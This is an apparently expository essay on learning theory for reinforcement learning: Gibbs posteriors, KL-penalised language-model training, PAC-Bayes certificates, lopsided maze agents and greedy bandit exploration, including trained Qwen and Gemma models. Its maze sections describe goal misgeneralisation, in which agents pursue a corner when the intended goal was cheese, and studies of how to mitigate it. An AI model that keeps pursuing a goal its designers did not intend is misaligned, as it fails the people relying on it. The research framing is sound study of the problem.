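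The formula does not predict how long agents keep a simple policy during training. In the gridworld experiments, each gradient step uses 9,600 episodes, so the example's n* of 19,800 episodes would take about two steps, but the agents typically keep one simple policy for hundreds of steps. A different β could close such a gap. With β = 0.01, n* rises to about three million episodes. But since nothing fixes β in advance, adjusting it to match the timing would not test the theory.

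### Which policies count as simple

A low λ means that many nearby weight settings do almost as well, but not necessarily that a person would call the policy simple. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that the theory therefore doesn't explain generalisation. If a learning method prefers simple functions, the reason must lie in its prior and its parameter-function map, and little about either follows from the general theorems.

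A model with one weight shows the difficulty. Let

f_w(x) = (1 − w)x + wx⁴ + w(1 − w)²,

and let every training example have input 1 and label 1. The model fits exactly at w = 0, where it computes the straight line x, and at w = 1, where it computes x⁴. The squared error is w²(1 − w)⁴, so λ is ½ at the line and ¼ at x⁴. With a uniform prior over w and 10,000 examples, the posterior gives the neighbourhood of x⁴ about ten times as much weight as the neighbourhood of the line. If we swap x and x⁴ in the formula for f_w, it favours the line instead. The theorem is correct in both cases, and the preference depends entirely on how the weights encode the functions. Skalse's own example is a model with 15 parameters that learns polynomials up to the fourth degree.

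In the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, one defender of the theory replied that λ is meant to measure how hard it is to refine almost-correct weights within a given model, not the length of a function's description, and that the former may matter more for learning. He thought the theory had nearly explained how models with more weights than examples *can* generalise, but was far from explaining why neural networks *do* generalise on real data. He saw its main value in explaining phase transitions. Skalse agreed that these were two separate questions about generalisation, and thought that studying the parameter-function map was a more promising approach to the second.

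Another defender called the polynomial example pathological and expected λ to correlate with description length in practice. Skalse also expected this correlation, but said it was an extra assumption about neural networks. *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* suggested that studying the parameter-function map is itself learning theory for singular models, so Skalse's alternative could count as part of the field he was criticising.

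A short verbal description of a learned behavior therefore can't replace an estimate of λ, just as it couldn't replace an estimate of prior probability.

### The pretrained model as the prior

Reinforcement learning for language models usually starts from a pretrained model that already writes fluent text. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analysed a common version of this training. Let π₀(x) be the probability that the pretrained model writes the text x, and let r(x) be the reward for x. Training looks for a model π that maximises

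E_π[r(x)] − c · KL(π‖π₀),

the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. (Korbak and colleagues write β for the penalty weight c, which works in the opposite direction to β in the Gibbs posterior.) The best possible model is

π*(x) = π₀(x) e^(r(x)/c) / Z.

The proof uses the same algebra as the proof that the Gibbs posterior minimises the linear PAC-Bayes bound. The objective equals c ln Z − c · KL(π‖π*), which is largest when π = π*. So π* is a Gibbs posterior whose prior is the pretrained model.

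Suppose the pretrained model answers a question with A 90% of the time, B 9% and C 1%. A earns a reward of 0, and B and C each earn 1. With c = 0.5, the reward multiplies the weights of B and C by e² ≈ 7.4, and after rescaling the probabilities are 55% for A, 41% for B and 4.5% for C. B is still nine times as likely as C, because the two earn the same reward. Without the penalty, a model that always answered C would score as well as one that always answered B. Korbak and colleagues call the resulting loss of variety *distribution collapse*.

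A hard rule that forbids certain texts works like exact fitting. The posterior gives those texts zero probability and keeps the relative probabilities of the others. We can sample from it by generating texts with the pretrained model and discarding the forbidden ones, which is guess and check applied to texts instead of weights.

The "prior" is now π₀, the result of long training on text, whereas P(f) was the share of random weight settings that compute a function f. If a fine-tuned model prefers B to C, this may be because B appeared more often in the pretraining data. In that case the pretrained model explains the preference, but the architecture and random initialisation may have had little to do with it.

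The posterior π* is also a distribution over texts, not over policies. A probability of 41% for B means that one trained model answers B 41% of the time. In the Gibbs posterior over policies, 41% would be the probability of drawing a policy of a certain kind, and that policy might behave the same way every time. π* also doesn't sharpen with more data, because its formula contains no n. Further training can bring the model closer to π*, but π* itself stays the same unless the reward or the penalty changes.

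Behaviors that are rare in the pretrained model can still become common if their reward is high enough. With c = 0.1, a text that starts out a billion times less likely than its alternative becomes equally likely if its reward is about 2.1 higher. The pretrained model's probabilities are therefore most informative about the trained policy when rewards are nearly equal or the penalty is strong.

Real training may not get close to π*, because the network may be unable to represent it or the optimiser may fail to find it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point. Early stopping also keeps the model close to the pretrained one, but the paper doubts that the convergence result holds for it, and regards such limiting results as only suggestive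 anyway. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why, in earlier experiments, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the pretrained model.

### Performance certificates for agents

PAC-Bayes Control, which Majumdar and colleagues began in 2018, avoids the problem of correlated steps by treating each whole environment as one example. If the environments are independent draws from one distribution and each run has a loss between 0 and 1, the bound for labelled examples applies unchanged.

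Bounds that use the individual steps must account for their correlation. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2010 and 2011 bounds were vacuous for tasks in which distant rewards matter. The number of episodes they needed grew as (1 − γ)^(−4), where γ is the discount factor, the number a reward is multiplied by for each step of delay. For γ = 0.99, this is a factor of 100 million. In the new bound, the factor is (1 − γ)^(−1), or 100.

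The new bound uses the *mixing time* t, roughly the number of steps after which an agent's situation no longer depends on where it started. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected return of policies drawn from Q is at least their estimated return minus

√( t · [KL(Q‖P) + ln(√2/δ)] · R²(1 − γ^(2H)) / [T(1 − γ²)] ),

where T is the number of episodes, H is their length and R is the largest reward per step. The estimate uses importance weights, as the posterior over policies does, but Zitouni and colleagues cap them. Since returns in their setting are never negative, the cap can only make the guarantee more cautious.

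Suppose episodes are long, with R = 1, γ = 0.99, T = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and a KL divergence of 50. Returns can then reach 100. The new bound's penalty is 5.2 for a mixing time of 10 steps and 52 for 1,000 steps. Treating each episode as a single example gives a penalty of 16.9, so the new bound is tighter only if the mixing time is below about 100 steps.

Zitouni and colleagues also built the bound into a training method and tested it on four simulated walking and running robots. The guaranteed return rose as the robots improved, and they did about as well as robots trained with the standard version of the same algorithm. However, the method has to estimate the mixing time from the data, and an estimate that is too low makes the guarantee stronger than is justified. The method also repeatedly moves the prior towards the current policy during training. It collects fresh episodes for each update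 to keep the prior independent of the data in the bound. But the KL divergence then measures only the most recent learning, as it did for image classifiers with priors fitted to part of the training set.

Like the bounds for classifiers, such a certificate doesn't predict which of several equally good policies training will produce. Suppose a maze is mirror-symmetric and the prior treats left and right alike. If the policies in Q go left whenever both directions are equally good, the policies in its mirror image go right. Q and its mirror image have the same expected return and KL divergence from the prior, so they have the same certificate when the data is mirrored too.

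## Asymmetric policies: the agent that prefers a corner

Suppose a trained mouse starts in the middle of a mirror-symmetric room with equal pieces of cheese in the left and right corners. If it goes left in 99 of 100 episodes, it has an *asymmetric policy*, because it treats equivalent options differently. The reward can't explain this preference, since it is the same in both corners.

### What symmetry requires

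Every policy π has a mirror image σπ, which takes the reflected action in the reflected situation. If π goes left at a fork, σπ goes right. The Gibbs posterior is proportional to P(π) e^(−nβGₙ(π)), so if the prior P and the estimated regret Gₙ are the same for a policy and its mirror image, the posterior is too:

p(σπ | data) = p(π | data).

Each left-preferring policy therefore has a right-preferring counterpart of equal probability, and the two kinds have the same total probability. (A real data set is rarely exactly symmetric. If every data set is as likely as its mirror image, the balance holds on average over data sets.)

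The symmetry argument doesn't limit how strongly a single agent can favor one direction. A symmetric posterior could be split evenly between agents that always go left and agents that always go right, or it could consist entirely of agents that choose left or right with equal probability at every fork. Which of these posteriors we get depends on how much of weight space each kind of policy occupies.

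To test for symmetry, we can train 100 agents, each with fresh initial weights and fresh data, and count how many prefer the left. If the posterior is symmetric, the count has a standard deviation of 5 and falls between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time. A split at least as uneven as 70 to 30 would occur by chance only about once in 13,000 experiments, so it would mean that the prior, the data or the optimiser favours one side. Small biases are much harder to detect. If the true probability of preferring the left were 55%, we would need about 800 agents to have a good chance of noticing.

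A count of 50 would not show that training draws samples from the posterior, because ordinary gradient descent passes the same test. In a fully connected network, you can mirror a policy by swapping the weights of the left and right inputs, and those of the left and right actions. Random initialisation draws all the weights within a layer from the same distribution, so the swapped weights are an equally likely starting point. From there, gradient descent on mirrored data ends at the mirrored policy. The test can reveal an asymmetric cause, but it can't distinguish posterior sampling from any other symmetric method.

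### Cheese in the corner

Elliott and colleagues trained agents on a simplified version of "cheese in the corner", a maze task from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025). A mouse and a piece of cheese occupy different cells of an open 11 × 11 grid, which gives 14,520 possible states. The mouse moves up, down, left or right, and reaching the cheese after T steps earns γ^(T−1), so longer routes earn less. The cheese is in the top-left corner in a fixed share of episodes and is equally likely to be in any cell in the rest.

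These episodes favour the top-left corner over the other three, so a preference for it doesn't contradict the symmetry argument. But swapping rows and columns leaves that corner in place, so the posterior should still give equal weight to agents that prefer going up and agents that prefer going left.

When the cheese was in the corner in 40% of episodes and γ was 0.98, the agents usually went through three policies, with a rapid change from each to the next. The table gives the estimated local learning coefficient of each policy, a measure of its complexity, averaged over 25 runs.

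| Policy | Behavior | Mean complexity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Goes up or left with probability ½ each, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| Corner-seeking | Takes a shortest path to the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if possible | 126 | 47 |
| Cheese-seeking | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Regret fell and complexity rose at each change, as the theory predicts. Elliott and colleagues chose these settings because they gave the largest share of runs with both changes, so runs with both were less common in other settings. Any method that learns simple behavior before complex behavior would also produce this pattern.

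The corner-seeking policy is far from optimal. When the cheese is in a random cell, the mouse finds it only if the cheese lies on a shortest path from the mouse to the corner, which is true of 29% of states. Including the episodes with cheese in the corner, the mouse finds the cheese in 57.5% of training episodes.

Some agents never went through the corner-seeking stage. Elliott and colleagues tried 12 settings, with 14 or 15 runs each. With γ = 0.99 and the cheese in the corner in 30% or 40% of episodes, all the agents went straight from the blind policy to the cheese-seeking one. With γ = 0.98 and the cheese in the corner in 30% of episodes, some agents did. The main advantage of corner-seeking over blind movement is that it wastes fewer steps, and wasted steps matter less when γ is high. Ten extra steps reduce the reward by 18% at γ = 0.98 but only 10% at γ = 0.99.

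A simple formula fits the number of gradient steps before the change from blind to corner-seeking:

−180 + 688α + 15/(1 − γ),

where α is the share of episodes with the cheese in a random cell. At α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, this gives about 990 steps. The positive sign in front of α is surprising. Elliott and colleagues expected random placement to strengthen the incentive to leave the blind policy, but in the fit, raising α from 0.4 to 0.7 delays the change by about 200 steps. A posterior would switch sooner if the better policy's advantage grew, so training seems to behave differently here.

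### When training shows only the corner

If the cheese is in the corner in every episode, the reward depends on the agent's behavior in only 120 of the 14,520 states. "Go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" then both have zero regret. Elliott and colleagues, citing earlier work by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, note that agents trained this way go to the corner even when the cheese is somewhere else.

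This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. A mouse that wandered at random in a new maze would have failed to generalise, but not misgeneralised its goal.

The training data explain why the agent goes to the top-left corner rather than the bottom-right one, but not why it goes to a corner instead of the cheese, because both policies earn the same reward. A prior that favours simple policies might explain this, since a corner-seeking agent can ignore where the cheese is. The complexity estimates of 126 and 329 are consistent with this explanation, but they come from agents trained with cheese in many places, so they also measure how precisely the weights must be set to do well when the cheese is outside the corner. To turn the explanation into a prediction, someone would have to estimate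 the volumes of the two policies using regret only from episodes with the cheese in the corner.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues analysed the less extreme case in which a few training mazes distinguish the two goals. Suppose such mazes make up 1% of training and returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in each of these mazes and nothing elsewhere, so its average loss is at most 0.01. Training that accepts any policy within 0.01 of the best can therefore end with this one. The loss may be much larger after deployment. If 90% of the new mazes distinguish the goals, and going to the corner can lose more than 0.5 in each of them, the theorem guarantees that some policy acceptable in training loses more than 0.45 on average.

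The theorem shows only that a misgeneralising policy can pass training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they don't model the inductive bias, which would determine how often training finds such a policy. The posterior account is an attempt to model that bias. By the crossover formula above, the posterior favours a simpler corner-seeking policy for longer when telltale mazes are rarer.

The proposed remedy is to let an adversary choose for training the mazes where the current policy has the most regret. Since the agent sees the whole maze, some policy is optimal in every maze and so has zero regret. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within 0.01 of this minimum therefore has an average regret of at most 0.01 in any mixture of the available mazes, including one made up entirely of mazes with the cheese far from the corner. The guarantee requires that training can include these mazes and that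 the reward is correct in them. In the experiments, ordinary training on a fixed mixture produced goal misgeneralisation. The adversarial methods were more robust, but they didn't always produce a policy with the guaranteed low regret.

### Symmetric behavior, asymmetric network

*Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same grid, trained some agents with the cheese placed uniformly at random. These agents skipped the intermediate stages and learned near-optimal policies. The paper looked inside their networks for signs that they handled some directions differently.

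Its main tool is the *susceptibility*, which estimates how the complexity of one part of the network would change if a particular starting position became slightly more common. The estimate comes from a random walk near the trained weights and requires no retraining. The team grouped the starting positions by where the mouse was relative to the cheese. They called a direction special, such as "mouse directly to the right of the cheese", if nearly all its susceptibilities were lower than nearly all those for diagonal positions.

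After 2,000 gradient steps, 80 of the 101 networks (79.2%) had one or two special directions.

| Position of the mouse relative to the cheese | Runs in which it was special |
|---|---|
| Left only | 18 |
| Above only | 18 |
| Right only | 13 |
| Below only | 9 |
| Left and above | 7 |
| Right and below | 5 |
| Left and below | 5 |
| Right and above | 4 |
| Above and below | 1 |
| Left and right | 0 |
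| None, or three or more | 21 |

The four counts for single directions are reasonably balanced. If all four were equally likely, chance would produce differences at least this large about a quarter of the time. The pairs show a pattern that symmetry doesn't predict. Of the 22 pairs, 21 are neighbouring directions, whereas choosing pairs at random would give about seven opposite pairs. Reflections and rotations of the grid turn neighbouring pairs only into other neighbouring pairs, so a symmetric posterior can still strongly favour one type over the other.

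The special directions also affect the network's internal workings. The team recorded a network's internal activity for one position, mirrored the cheese to the other side of the mouse and recorded it again. They then added increasing amounts of the difference between the two recordings to the original activity until the network's preferred action changed. At the last hidden layer, special directions needed a larger amount than the others in 76% of 79 runs.

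These agents take a near-optimal route from every direction, so strictly speaking the asymmetry is in how their weights compute the policy, not in the policy itself. Only a distribution over weights, not one over functions, can represent this asymmetry.

The asymmetry partly fades as training continues. At the end of training, only 2 of 97 networks had special directions by the same criterion, though the directions that had been special were still harder to steer. The estimated complexity of the whole network fell in all 28 runs the team compared, typically to about a quarter of its value at the start of the near-optimal stage. This decline fits the idea that more data favour the simpler of equally good solutions.

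### Four explanations of a lopsided agent

If we see a single agent prefer one corner, at least four explanations are possible, and they predict different effects of changing the training.

| Explanation | What to change | Expected result | Posterior account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided data | Mirror the training mazes | The preference flips | Predicts it |
| Lopsided architecture | Mirror the architecture | The majority preference flips | Predicts it, given a measured prior |
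| One random draw | Use fresh initial weights | Preferences balance over many runs | Predicts the balance, allows the lopsided agent |
| A simpler policy that persists | Train for longer | The preference weakens or disappears | Predicts an early simple policy, but not how long it lasts |

Elliott and colleagues tested the effect of lopsided data by adding episodes in which the mouse starts directly to the right of the cheese. Such episodes normally make up about 4% of the total. With uniform placement, "right" became the only special direction in 13 of 101 runs. This rose to 60 of 100 runs when the share was 23%, and to 77 of 100 when it was 33%. The posterior account predicts that lopsided data can change how often each direction becomes special, but so does almost any account of learning.

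The network in these experiments isn't perfectly mirror-symmetric. Its last pooling step shrinks each row from four cells to two, using windows that are three cells wide and start two cells apart. Two such windows span five cells, so one must extend past an end of the row, which makes left and right different. Up and down differ for the same reason. The network is still symmetric under swapping rows and columns, so left should be equivalent to above, and right to below.

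The counts fit this pattern well. Including runs with a pair of special directions, "left" and "above" were special in 30 runs each, "right" in 22 and "below" in 20. But this is weak evidence, because among runs with one special direction, left and above lead right and below by 36 to 22, and chance would produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time. A better test would move the overhanging window to the other end and count the special directions again.

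For uniformly placed cheese, most of the variation between runs came from the initial weights. Elliott and colleagues took the starting weights of two agents, one with "right" as its special direction and one with "left", and retrained from each with new random episodes. Every new agent had the same special direction as the original. (The paper gives both five and ten as the number of runs from each starting point.) They caution that their small grid and large batches limit the effect of randomness in individual episodes, so other tasks may differ.

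This dependence on the starting weights is compatible with posterior sampling, as the earlier linear model with two weights showed. But symmetry doesn't imply that about 80% of the networks should have special directions, since a posterior in which no network had any would be equally symmetric.

The posterior account predicts that simple policies can be ahead early in training, but it doesn't predict how long they last. In the follow-up, only 35% of 105 runs had reached the cheese-seeking policy after 5,000 gradient steps, but 91% had reached it by the end of training.

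An experiment that removed a few training states suggests why agents get stuck. The team removed the states where the mouse starts on the left wall with the cheese just to the right of the top-left corner, or in the top row with the cheese just below that corner. These are at most 22 of the 14,520 states and make up fewer than one episode in 1,000. Without them, only 67% of 100 runs reached the cheese-seeking policy by the end. When the team instead removed the matching states at the bottom-right corner, 89% of runs did.

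Such a small change to the data hardly affects the regret of either policy, so it should hardly affect their posterior odds. A more natural explanation is the path that gradient descent takes. In the removed states, a mouse that goes to the corner ends up next to the cheese, so one stray step earns a reward and provides a signal to look for the cheese. Removing these states makes the better policy harder to find, even though it is still better.

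An old policy might also leave traces inside the network after the behavior has changed. Elliott and colleagues suggested that a cheese-seeking network may keep a simple routine for positions that the corner-seeking policy already handled, such as when the mouse is to the right of the cheese or below it. They compared 79 runs that had gone through the corner-seeking stage with 25 that had skipped it. If the stage left such a routine behind, the first group should be especially hard to steer in these two directions. Instead, the extra resistance at the end of training averaged 0.18 in that group and 0.30 in the runs that had skipped the stage. The asymmetry is real, but it doesn't seem to be left over from the earlier policy.

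Preferences can persist for another reason when the task changes. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 96 maze agents to reach one object and then another. Agents kept preferences for the first object's colour or shape even when the second object had neither. When the two objects shared a colour or a shape, reversing the training order could change the final preferences considerably.

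Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whichever order the data arrive in, so a single posterior based on both stages can't account for an effect of order. One could instead treat the network from the first stage as the prior for the second, as with pretrained language models, but then the agent's earlier training, rather than its random initialisation, would explain the persistence.

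## Greedy policies: simple, rewarded or copied

People call an agent greedy for two different behaviors. It may take the nearest reward and miss a larger one later, or it may stop trying new options too early and settle for the best one it has found.

The first habit appears at a fork where the left branch gives a reward of 1 immediately and the right branch gives a reward of 2 one step later. With a discount factor of γ, the right branch is worth 2γ, so the best policy goes left when γ is below ½ and right when it is above ½. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork with the same threshold. An agent trained with γ = 0.4 that goes left has learned what its training rewarded, although an observer who cares about the total reward would call it greedy.

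The second habit appears in *bandit* problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines, or *arms*, with unknown average payouts. Suppose one arm always pays 0.5, while the other has a 0.4 probability of always paying 1 and a 0.6 probability of always paying nothing. The second arm's expected payout is 0.4, so a greedy agent never tries it and earns 5 in ten pulls. An agent that tries it once and then keeps the better arm earns 6.7 on average. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* gives a similar example, in which a greedy system repeats its first choice forever, and explains that this happens because what the system learns depends on what it tries.

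### Why a greedy rule might start ahead

Let p be the probability that the unknown arm pays 1, s the payout of the known arm, and T the number of pulls left. The greedy rule tries the unknown arm if p > s. The best rule tries it if

p > s / (T − s(T − 1)).

With s = 0.5 and T = 10, this lowers the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.09. The greedy rule compares two numbers, while the far-sighted rule combines three, so on the posterior account the greedy rule places fewer conditions on the weights and has more prior probability. The far-sighted rule becomes more probable only after the greedy rule's extra regret has added up over many episodes.

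Under the Gibbs posterior of Elliott and colleagues, the odds in favour of the greedy rule after n episodes are the prior odds times e^(−nβδG), where δG is the rule's extra regret per episode. In an invented example, the prior odds are 2²⁰ to 1, δG is 0.01 and β is 1.

| Episodes | Odds, greedy to far-sighted |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 to 1 |
| 500 | 7,065 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 48 to 1 |
| 1,390 | About even |
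| 2,000 | 1 to 463 |

The lead lasts for 20 ln 2/0.01, or about 1,390 episodes. Making the prior odds 1,024 times larger would add only 693 episodes, while halving the regret gap would add 1,386. If the gap were zero, the greedy rule would keep its lead forever. (The calculation leaves out any difference in the two rules' local learning coefficients, which would also shift the crossover.)

A preference for simplicity favours greed in some tasks but not in others, because greedy rules are not always simpler. "Try the unknown arm first" is simpler than either rule above, and it explores. With many arms, "choose the arm with the fewest pulls" takes as little computation as "choose the arm with the highest average", and it never stops exploring. In a corridor with a few small coins and a large prize at the right-hand end, "always go right" is far-sighted and probably simpler than "go to the nearest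 coin".

### Language models that learn to gamble

In *When Greedy Wins* (2025, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 language models with three and seven billion weights on bandit problems and counted how often the models gave up on the best arm. Each problem had five arms. In the main setting, the arms' average payouts and the noise in each payout both came from normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. Before each pull, the model received each arm's pull count and average payout so far, then wrote out its reasoning and named an arm. Training episodes had 50 pulls and test episodes had up to 300.

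The teacher in two of the four training methods was *UCB* (upper confidence bound), a standard algorithm that picks the arm with the highest value of

Q + C √(ln t / N),

where Q is the arm's average payout, N is the number of times the agent has pulled it, t is the total number of pulls and C is a constant, here 0.5. The second term is a bonus for arms with few pulls. It grows slowly while an arm goes unused, so UCB never abandons an arm for good.

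In the first method, *imitation*, the model learned to reproduce about 32,000 worked UCB calculations. The other three used reinforcement learning with different rewards. The *original* reward was the arm's noisy payout. The *strategic* reward ranged from 0 for the arm with the lowest true average payout to 1 for the arm with the highest, which removed the noise. The *algorithmic* reward was 1 if the model chose the same arm as UCB and 0 otherwise, so the model could find its own way to match UCB's choices.

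The table gives the results for the larger model over 300 pulls in the main setting. The last column shows the share of episodes with a suffix failure, Chen and colleagues' term for an episode in which the agent never chose the best arm after pull 150.

| Agent | Average reward | Chose best arm | Chose arm with highest average so far | Abandoned best arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy algorithm | 1.01 | 71.7% | 98.3% | 25.0% |
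| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 95.4% | 4.7% |
| Model before training | 0.79 | 63.1% | 65.4% | 0% |
| Imitation | 1.05 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 6.2% |
| Original reward | 1.01 | 79.8% | 91.7% | 4.7% |
| Strategic reward | 1.01 | 81.1% | 95.8% | 6.2% |
| Algorithmic reward | 1.05 | 85.7% | 97.0% | 9.4% |

All four methods lowered the model's regret to about the level of the standard algorithms. For the algorithmic reward, the gain of 0.26 per pull adds up to about 78 units of reward over an episode. The trained models also handled episodes six times as long as those in training. But within an episode, they tended to choose the best arm either almost always or hardly ever, as a greedy algorithm does. They did poorly in tests where more noise made the best arm harder to identify, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the models' greedy bias.

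The evidence of abandoned exploration is weaker than it looks from the percentages, because each row covers only 64 episodes. The highest rate for a trained model, 9.4%, is six episodes, compared with three for UCB, and chance would produce a difference that large about half the time. The untrained model had none, and that difference is more convincing because chance would produce it only about 3% of the time.

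Training affected the smaller model differently, so reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model give up on good arms more often. Before training, the smaller model abandoned the best arm in 12.5% of episodes. Training with the original reward lowered this to 7.8% and with the strategic reward to 1.6%, while the algorithmic reward raised it to 17.2%.

The written reasoning helps explain the effect of the algorithmic reward. In the main setting, the larger model settled on a formula that it used in 98% of its answers:

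Q + C √(ln(N + 1) / N).

The model's formula omits the total number of pulls t, so an arm's bonus stays the same until the agent pulls that arm again. With C = 1 and two pulls of an arm, the bonus stays at 0.74, while in the real UCB formula it is 1.40 after 50 total pulls and 1.69 after 300. If an arm's average trails that of a well-tested leading arm by more than 0.74 after two unlucky pulls, the agent never pulls it again unless the leading arm's average falls. The model also made arithmetic mistakes, and when it didn't follow its own formula, it chose the greedy arm more than 86% of the time.

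The shortened formula needs one fewer number and agrees with UCB on most pulls, the kind of compromise a preference for simplicity would produce. But Chen and colleagues found the correct formula in the model's answers early in training, usually with calculation mistakes. They suggest that training discouraged the formula because of these arithmetic errors. Nobody has measured the prior probability of either formula, so the posterior account is only one possible explanation.

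### Greed from pretraining

A language model may be greedy before anyone trains it on bandits. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights. With ten arms and 50 pulls, the smallest model tried four arms on average and the two larger ones tried six or seven. They tried hardly any new arms after the first ten pulls. Without written reasoning, all three models tried only about a quarter of the arms.

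The models' problem was not simply ignorance of better methods. When Schmied and colleagues asked the largest model to write out the UCB algorithm, do the calculation and act on it, 87% of its calculations identified the right arm. In those cases it still took the best arm it had already tried 58% of the time, and the arm its calculation favoured only 21% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 64% instead of 58%.)

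If one action appeared many times in its history, the smallest model also chose that action up to 96% of the time, even when it earned little reward. Schmied and colleagues suspect that this comes from pretraining, because models that learn by imitation often copy recent actions. This is plausible for the repetition, but the largest model repeated the frequent action only 14% of the time and was still greedy. Copying the history therefore doesn't explain the largest model's greedy choices, although pretraining could have caused them in some other way.

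Reinforcement learning made the smallest Gemma model explore more. The share of arms it tried fell at first, then ended about 12 percentage points higher than before training. A bonus of 1 for each untried arm raised the share further, from 50% to 70%. The larger Qwen model became greedier with training. Both changes moved the models towards behavior that earned more, because the Qwen model had initially taken the best-looking arm too rarely and the Gemma model had tried too few arms.

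All these models started from pretrained weights, so their greed isn't evidence about the prior of a randomly initialised network.

### When greed pays

In Chen and colleagues' test, the greedy algorithm and UCB both earned an average of 0.91 per pull over the first 50 pulls. UCB was ahead only in longer episodes, by 0.03 per pull after 300 pulls. Training episodes had 50 pulls, so the rewards gave almost no advantage to UCB's exploration over the greedy policy. Under the posterior account, the prior determines which policy is learned when two earn the same reward. But a learner without a bias toward simple rules could also become greedy here, because the greedy policy earned as much as UCB.

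In some problems, a greedy policy remains nearly optimal for much longer, but with few arms it can fail badly. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.6, and both otherwise give 0. A greedy agent tries each once. With probability 0.06, the better arm gives 0 and the worse arm gives 1. The worse arm's average then stays above 0, so the agent keeps pulling it forever and loses an average of 0.3 per pull.

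With many good arms, such bad luck costs little, because another good arm is available. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*, study problems where the number of arms within ε of a perfect success rate is roughly proportional to ε. If there are m arms and T pulls, earlier work showed that the total regret of a greedy agent is at most about

m + T/m,

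leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of trying every arm once. With 100 arms and 10,000 pulls, the formula gives 200, or 2% of the best possible reward. Overman and Bayati prove the same rate for a softer rule that picks arms at random, with a preference for high averages that strengthens over time. The same kind of rule can lose a constant amount per pull when there are only a few arms.

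They suggest an analogy with reinforcement learning for language models. If a pretrained model already produces correct answers fairly often, training can make those answers more common without deliberate exploration. They stress that their theorem doesn't describe real language-model training, where problems differ and answers share the same weights. Still, the theorem is a reason not to treat every greedy agent as biased. If good options are plentiful, the regret gap is tiny, and both the reward and the prior may favour a greedy policy.

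### Discounting and rare lessons

A low discount factor can also make an agent greedy, independently of the prior. In the example with one known and one unknown arm, if the pulls never end, trying the unknown arm is worthwhile only when γ is above ⅓. Real tasks often need a higher γ. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compared an agent that planned only for reward with one that also valued information. With γ = 0.9, the two behaved identically in a bandit task, gathering information about twice before acting. With γ = 0.99, the agent that valued information succeeded 22 percentage points more often. Both agents calculated their plans instead of learning them, so the probabilities of randomly initialised networks played no part.

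Chen and colleagues used γ = 0.95 between pulls for the original and strategic rewards. A payout 20 pulls away counts for 36% of its value, which discourages exploration. But discounting can't be the whole explanation, because the model with the algorithmic reward abandoned the best arm most often, and its reward depended only on matching UCB at each pull, not on later payouts.

There is also a connection between discounting and simplicity. If γ = 0, the best action depends only on the immediate reward, and a single policy is optimal however the environment responds to actions. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) estimated how many policies can be optimal in randomly generated environments, and found that the number grows gradually with γ. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar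 argument for agents that infer a reward from an expert's behavior. They conclude that a shorter horizon reduces overfitting when there are few demonstrations. (Their definition lets the reward vary almost freely, which seems to undermine the count. Any policy is optimal at every γ for a reward that pays 1 for that policy's own actions and 0 for all others.)

These counts support the idea that a far-sighted agent has more to learn about its environment, but they don't show that a far-sighted policy has a low prior probability. For example, "always go right" may be the best policy in only one environment out of a thousand and still be very common among random networks.

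Chen and colleagues attribute their trained models' greedy choices to a shortage of useful examples and the difficulty of linking an early choice to a later reward. UCB picks the arm with the highest average on 83% of the first 50 pulls, and more often later. A model can learn when to pick a different arm only from the remaining pulls.

Imitation training still provides a lot of evidence against the greedy rule, though, because the training set would contain about 5,500 examples in which UCB did not choose the greedy arm. If the likelihood allows for 5% wrong labels, each mismatch divides the greedy rule's weight by 19, so five mismatches are enough to cancel a prior advantage of 2²⁰. A purely greedy policy should therefore disappear quickly, and it did. After imitation training, the larger model chose the greedy arm on 83.5% of the first 50 pulls, almost exactly as often as UCB, so most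 of its greedy behavior was copied from UCB.

### How to test the posterior account

The closest thing to a measurement of greedy policies' complexity comes from psychology. In *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, Binz and Schulz (2022) trained networks to maximise reward on two-armed bandits while limiting the KL divergence between the distribution of the networks' weights and a prior. They mention the connection to PAC-Bayes bounds. They varied the limit and analysed how the networks chose.

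| Limit on KL divergence | How the networks chose |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 nats | Noisily, with a weak preference for the higher estimated payout |
| 100 to 1,000 nats | Increasingly by sampling from their uncertainty about each arm |
| 1,000 to 10,000 nats | Mostly by such sampling, with a small UCB-like bonus for uncertain arms |

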